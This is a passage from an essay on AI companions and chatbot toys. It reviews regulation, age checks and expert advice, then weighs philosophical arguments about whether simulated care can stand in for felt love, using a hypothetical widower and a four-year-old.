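The reminders probably help less than they seem to. Most teenagers already know that a chatbot isn't a person, and some feel understood by it anyway. Telling a user that the chatbot isn't human also leaves open whether it cares about him, a question Kim's second chatbot answered directly. The law's definition of a companion seems broad enough to include many talking toys, but a notice every three hours is little use to a three-year-old who plays for ten minutes at a time. The rule on suicidal thoughts is more promising because it changes what the product does when a child is in danger.

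Character.AI went further than the law. It had accepted users from the age of 13, but in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Such a limit depends on reliable age checks. Robb and Mann found that companion platforms relied on users to report their own age, so children can get access by lying. Teenagers can also have the same conversations with a general chatbot. Pew data reported by Scientific American show that 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, so limits on companion apps alone will miss many of those who confide in AI.

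Lawmakers have given AI toys less attention. The bioethicist Łukasz Kamieński told Spichak that the toys are "a totally unregulated area," although existing product and privacy laws presumably still apply. Two US senators sent questions to AI toy companies in December 2025, and some toys have been recalled for engaging children in sexual conversations.

Experts' advice to parents varies with the child's age and with how much risk the experts will accept. The Canadian Paediatric Society says that children under five should not have AI toys. The Cambridge researchers instead want clearer labels and limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and they advise parents to keep the toys in shared rooms and play alongside their children. If a child says he is sad and the toy mishears him, a parent who is playing too can comfort him.

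## Arguments that felt care matters whatever its effects

In one hypothetical case, a widower of 78 talks to an AI companion every evening. He knows roughly how it works and is sure that it feels nothing for him. In another, a four-year-old talks at bedtime to a toy dinosaur with a chatbot inside, and she is too young to understand that it can't love her. Suppose that both do exactly as well as they would with a loving person in the companion's place. They sleep as soundly, have as many friends and score the same on every test of loneliness or attachment.

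No real companion has come close to this. But imagining one lets us set aside all the good that love does by changing how people behave. If these two lives still lack something, love must matter for its own sake. Several philosophers and psychologists think it does, although some of their arguments depend on love's effects.

### A right to be loved

The philosopher Matthew Liao argued in 2006 that children have a human right to be loved. He reasoned that people have a right to whatever is essential for a good life, and that parental love is essential for a child's. Cowden (2012), in *Do Children Have Rights?*, breaks Liao's definition of parental love into five parts. A loving parent seeks intense interaction with the child, tries to stay physically and emotionally close to her, promotes her well-being for her own sake, values her for her own sake, and wants her to love them back. Foster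 parents and nannies can love a child this way too. Liao adds that they must have the emotions, not just act as if they did.

Liao presents the claim that children need love as an empirical one. He relies partly on René Spitz's 1940s studies of infants in institutions. In one study, 37% of these infants had died by the age of two, compared with none of those whose mothers looked after them. Liao also cites experiments on monkeys raised in isolation.

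Cowden replies that these infants and monkeys lacked far more than love. The babies in Spitz's foundling home had no toys and spent most of the day alone in their cots. Spitz didn't even think the attention mothers gave in his comparison nursery amounted to love. Some of the monkeys had spent their first year in a steel chamber without seeing another animal. Later research on orphanages has the same weakness.

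Liao (2012) offered further evidence in *Why Children Need to Be Loved*. Cowden answered that this evidence still came from measuring the usual expressions of love, and that researchers can hardly measure a parent's inner feeling separately. The criticism is fair, but it also weakens Cowden's own conclusion that children don't need the feeling. She shows that love isn't enough, because some parents who love their children beat them. To show that it isn't necessary, she would need a study of children who had everything except love and did well, and she offers none.

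Her other objection is that a right requires somebody with a duty to fulfill it, and people can't love on command. Liao thinks they have some control, because they can give themselves reasons to feel something, reflect on what causes their emotions, and put themselves in situations that bring on feelings. In *The Right to Be Loved*, a review of Liao's later book on the subject, Rainbolt (2016) says he tried all three methods and still couldn't love his sons until they were four or five months old.

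Even if parents can't love at will and children therefore have no right to their love, an unloved child may still lack something important. Suppose Rainbolt fed and rocked his sons in those months just as a loving father would have. Liao would have to say the babies were missing something, and Cowden would have to say they weren't.

### Loving treatment without love

Children need loving treatment, but it doesn't follow that they need someone who feels love. One of Liao's two reasons why pretending isn't enough is that people can't keep it up for long, so the child will eventually notice. This reason concerns love's effects, and it may not apply to a machine that never tires.

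Liao's other reason is an analogy with a friend who repays a five-dollar debt with a forged note. He says she hasn't really repaid it, even if the lender spends the note and never finds out. Cowden thinks the friend has met her duty to the lender, because the note worked as money, though she may have wronged others by using it. Liao seems right about the money, but the analogy doesn't settle much about love. The forged note doesn't repay the debt because the lender was owed real money, and the two philosophers disagree about whether children are owed real love.

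Cowden's best example is a conscientious nurse or foster parent who never comes to love a child but gives her everything she needs. It would be odd to call this caregiver's affectionate behavior wrong. But the caregiver thinks the child's interests matter, and may act for the child's sake, whereas an AI companion with no inner life doesn't value anyone. So the example suggests that a child can do without her caregiver's love, but not that she can do without mattering to anyone.

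In *The State's Duty to Ensure Children Are Loved*, Ferracioli (2014) tries to avoid the dispute over evidence by arguing that love gives a childhood meaning, whatever it does for the child's health or happiness. To show that happiness isn't enough, she uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people a convincing illusion of a wonderful life. She says most of us would be horrified to see children plugged into it until adolescence.

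Ferracioli argues that a loving relationship gives a child's life meaning partly because the child knows that she matters to someone. Loving parents will also do more for their child than they are morally required to, such as working extra hours to pay for piano lessons. Ferracioli concedes that carers paid by the state to form similar relationships with children could play a similar role, but objects that they would be less reliable. A paid carer would be just as willing to look after another child and might leave for a better job, while a loving parent would stay with a child who became gravely ill.

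Here, Ferracioli's case depends on love's effects, much like the studies of commitment in foster parents. *Unreliable Love* (Grahle, 2016) disputes even this case, arguing that loving parents can be wrong about what is good for their child, and that their devotion then makes their influence harder to escape. The state can retrain or replace a bad professional. A company could likewise correct bad advice in all its toys overnight, though it could make good advice worse just as quickly.

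Ferracioli argues that a child can't know that she matters to someone if it isn't true. This part of the argument doesn't depend on reliability. The four-year-old may believe that her dinosaur loves her, and the belief may make her happy, but it is still false.

### Deception

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, make false belief their main objection to robots that offer companionship to old people. They argue that when someone feels loved by a robot, it is usually because he mistakenly thinks, perhaps without realizing it, that the robot cares. They think people have a modest duty to see the world as it is, but their more important point is that most people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. An illusion of love doesn't give people what they want, so it leaves them no better off even if they enjoy it. Anyone who sets out to create that illusion is manipulating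 them, even if the aim is to make them happy.

This argument would hold even if outcomes were equal. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines a future in which robots provide all the care for very old people, and calls it a dystopia. He asks readers to judge that future by objective elements of welfare rather than by how happy people are.

The Sparrows also appeal to the experience machine, which most people say they wouldn't enter. But the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported in 2010 that many people would choose to stay in such a machine if they learned they had been in it all along, so some of the reluctance may come from attachment to the life one already has. A more ordinary case supports the Sparrows better. A woman who discovered that her husband had spent 40 years pretending to love her would probably think something had been wrong with the marriage that whole time.

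Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, object to deception on different grounds. They accept puppet shows, where adults encourage children to believe in the puppets for fun. They think the illusion becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate what a robot can do. They expect a child left mostly to a robot to form an insecure attachment at best. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) again argue that deception by robots is wrong because of the harm it does to people and society. These are good reasons for caution about real products, but they would be much weaker if the dinosaur did as much good as a loving person.

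It is also hard to tell how far young children are deceived. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a study in which preschoolers played with a robot dog, Aibo, and a stuffed dog. About two-thirds of the children said that Aibo had thoughts or feelings, but they said much the same about the stuffed dog, so some were probably pretending. However, observers saw children mistreat the stuffed dog 184 times and Aibo only 39 times.

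Explaining how robots work may not help much. In another study that the Sharkeys describe, 60 children aged 5 to 13 met two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When one robot failed to answer, children decided it was deaf, shy or asleep. Researchers showed the children how the robots worked, but this didn't seem to change how the children saw the robots.

People with dementia are another difficult case. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, point out that human carers often have to use white lies and misdirection. A carer might tell a woman who keeps asking for her dead husband that he is out, so she doesn't have to hear of his death again. If that is kind, deceiving someone for her own comfort can't always be wrong. But the carer chooses the lie for this woman and can drop it if it upsets her, whereas a company may build the same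 illusion into every robot it sells.

### Simulated feeling and the cost of empathy

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who has spent decades studying how people relate to computers, objects to simulated care even when people know it is simulated. She accepts that simulated thinking may be a kind of thinking, but says that simulated feeling is never feeling. An AI companion has had no childhood and has nobody to lose, so in her view it has no standing to talk to people about love or grief.

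Sparrow and Sparrow similarly argue that sometimes the only fitting response to someone's suffering is to show that we share the same frailties, as when a friend's grief moves us to tears. This explains why it is wrong for a chatbot to tell the widower that it knows how hard it is to lose a wife. But not all consolation depends on shared experience. A 22-year-old nurse who has never lost anyone can still comfort him, although she knows she will lose people one day.

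In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), the psychologist Anat Perry argues that human empathy has a value AI empathy lacks, because people have to ration the time and effort it takes. A friend who spends an evening listening to the widower has chosen him over other things she could have done. A chatbot can offer the same words to a million people at once, so its attention doesn't single him out. Perry later worked on the experiments in which a human or AI label changed how people felt about the same reply.

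How much someone gives up can't fully explain why people value their care. A nephew who visits only because he hopes to inherit the house may give up more of his weekend than a friend who loves coming. Running an AI companion also costs money, but nobody would feel more loved on learning that the company's electricity bill had doubled. People seem to value trouble taken for their sake because it is evidence that the other person cares, and the caring is what matters to them.

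If Perry's point is only about evidence, it concerns perceived care and would explain why some people in those experiments chose to wait for a human reply. But if the friend's caring is valuable even when the widower never learns how hard it was for her, the point supports the view that felt care matters in itself.

### In defense of simulated empathy

Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom defend AI's expressions of empathy in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). They point out that human empathy is often in short supply. People tire of one another's troubles and sympathize more readily with those who resemble them. An AI can respond kindly at any hour without favoring its own group, and they think this could improve people's lives despite serious risks.

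This is a strong case for using the technology, but it concerns how AI makes people feel, and we have already supposed that the companion does its users good. Someone could accept this case and still think the widower lacks something. Inzlicht and Cameron also worked on the study in which people tended to choose human replies over AI ones.

In a 2025 essay for *The New Yorker*, Bloom argued that loneliness is unpleasant but motivates people to seek company and to notice when they are driving others away. A companion that removed the loneliness might also remove that motivation. This is an objection to a harmful effect, so it doesn't show that felt care matters in itself. It also has little force for a man whose friends are dead and who can't leave the house.

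Defenders also compare companions to fiction, which can comfort readers who know it is invented. In 2024 the philosophers Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts proposed that people who interact with chatbots are playing an elaborate game of make-believe, in which they imagine that the chatbot has a life of its own. The widower may be doing the same when he says goodnight to his companion. Unlike a novel, the companion answers him by name and has no ending, so he has fewer reminders that he is pretending.

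Pets are a weaker comparison. A widower can take great comfort in a dog that doesn't know his wife has died, so people don't need to be understood to feel better. But the dog may well be fond of him and glad when he comes home. A goldfish would be a closer match because it probably feels no such affection, and few people would say it had replaced a spouse.

### The widower and the child

The objections apply differently to the two users.

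| Objection | Widower | Four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| The companion creates a false belief | Hardly, while he remembers what it is | Probably, though she may be partly pretending |
| Nothing it says costs anyone any trouble for the user's sake | Yes, if he values the trouble | She is too young to mind, but might later |
| It can't recognize the user as someone who matters | Yes | Yes, but her parents can |
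| Everyone needs someone who loves them | Less clearly, since the arguments for a right concern children | Yes, if Liao or Ferracioli is right |

The deception argument is weakest in the widower's case. Sparrow and Sparrow mention undeceived people like him in a footnote, where they compare the pleasure such a person might take in a robot to enjoying an interesting view. That comparison is too weak for what present companions can do. The Sparrows also wrote that no robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. This was reasonable in 2006, but people have since reported feeling heard by chatbots they knew were chatbots. However, the Sparrows also doubted that the benefit would last, and the trials so far mostly support them.

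A man can be certain that his companion has no feelings and still think of it, perhaps wrongly, as one continuing "she" who was there yesterday. The philosopher Jonathan Birch warned in 2025 that chatbots create the illusion of a single partner who persists through a conversation, even though different computers in different places may produce successive replies.

Another of Sparrow and Sparrow's arguments applies to the widower even if he makes no mistake. They point out that when an old person tells a cleaner where to put the armchair, another human being treats her wishes as important. A robot could move the chair to the same spot without giving her that recognition. Likewise, the widower's companion may remember that he hates being called "dear," but nobody has decided to respect his wish.

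This is a reason not to treat the companion as a replacement for people, but it is not a reason to take it away, since he had no loving listener in the evenings before he got it. Sparrow and Sparrow propose asking well-informed older people whether they would choose robots over realistic alternatives, including fewer hours of human care, and not just over no care at all. They cite Australian figures from 1999 in which older people living alone spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves. For such a person, an hour with the cleaner may be worth more than a companion that is always on.

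If the widower develops dementia, he may forget what the companion is, which would make his case more like the child's. He could decide now whether he wants to keep it if that happens. The four-year-old has never been able to make that choice, so her parents have to make it for her.

If the girl's parents love her and put her to bed, she already has the felt care that Liao and Ferracioli think she needs. Her belief that the toy dinosaur cares about her is a small mistake, much like her beliefs about her other toys. If the dinosaur has taken over most of her care, she has nobody who values her for her own sake, even if she is thriving and never suspects it. Ferracioli points out that people often recognize only later what gave their childhood meaning. At 15, the girl might look back and conclude that for years nobody had really been with her at bedtime. Someone who thinks that only experiences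 matter would reply that nothing was wrong until she had that thought. Many parents would side with the girl, though no study could settle the disagreement.

Sharkey and Sharkey quote an online review of a talking Hello Kitty robot, though they couldn't authenticate it. The reviewer, who worked from home, was delighted that her little boy now called the robot "Kitty Mommy," hardly talked to her and no longer asked her to read to him. If the review is genuine, the boy's main loss was that his mother, who presumably loved him, had stopped reading to him, rather than that the robot felt nothing for him.
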